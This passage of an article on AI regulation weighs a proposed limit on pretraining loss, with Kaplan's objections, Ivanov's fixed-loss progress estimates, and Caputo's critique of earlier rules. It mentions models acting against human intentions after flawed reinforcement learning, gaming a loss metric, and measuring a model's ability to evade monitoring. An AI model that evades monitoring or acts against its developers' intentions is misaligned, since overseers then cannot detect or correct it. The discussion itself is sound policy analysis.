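But someone still has to choose the level, which requires a curve relating loss to danger. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can match past losses to past abilities, but it would have to extrapolate to set a limit just above the loss at which the next dangerous ability would appear.

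Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his three objections to basing a limit on loss.

The most important problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect the capabilities added by reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

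Kaplan also objects that companies could easily evade a limit by changing the training to worsen the measured loss without making the model worse. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite loss but could still be arbitrarily capable.

Finally, a limit on pretraining could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

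To estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss, Ivanov fitted a linear function of loss and release date to the index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for leading companies, a limit would roughly halve the pace. A threshold 50 points away would take 7.2 years to reach instead of 3.8.

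That would be a valuable delay, but Ivanov doubts whether the result would transfer to closed models under an actual limit. Companies would then put all their effort into the remaining methods. The straight line also assumes that gains at a fixed loss continue at a steady rate. Models would stay below the threshold for longer than estimated if those gains level off, and for less time if redirected spending speeds them up.

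The same difficulty affected earlier rules. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws in several jurisdictions largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Caputo also saw growing evidence that pretraining was hitting a wall, which the losses of 2026 contradict. But both pretraining and reasoning have since produced large gains, so the objection to relying on one input doesn't depend on pretraining having stalled.

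Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together they would cover more routes to danger and be harder to game. But the new measures would bring back the problems of saturated tests and uncertain scales, and the company would need a curve relating each measure to harm before it could set a limit.
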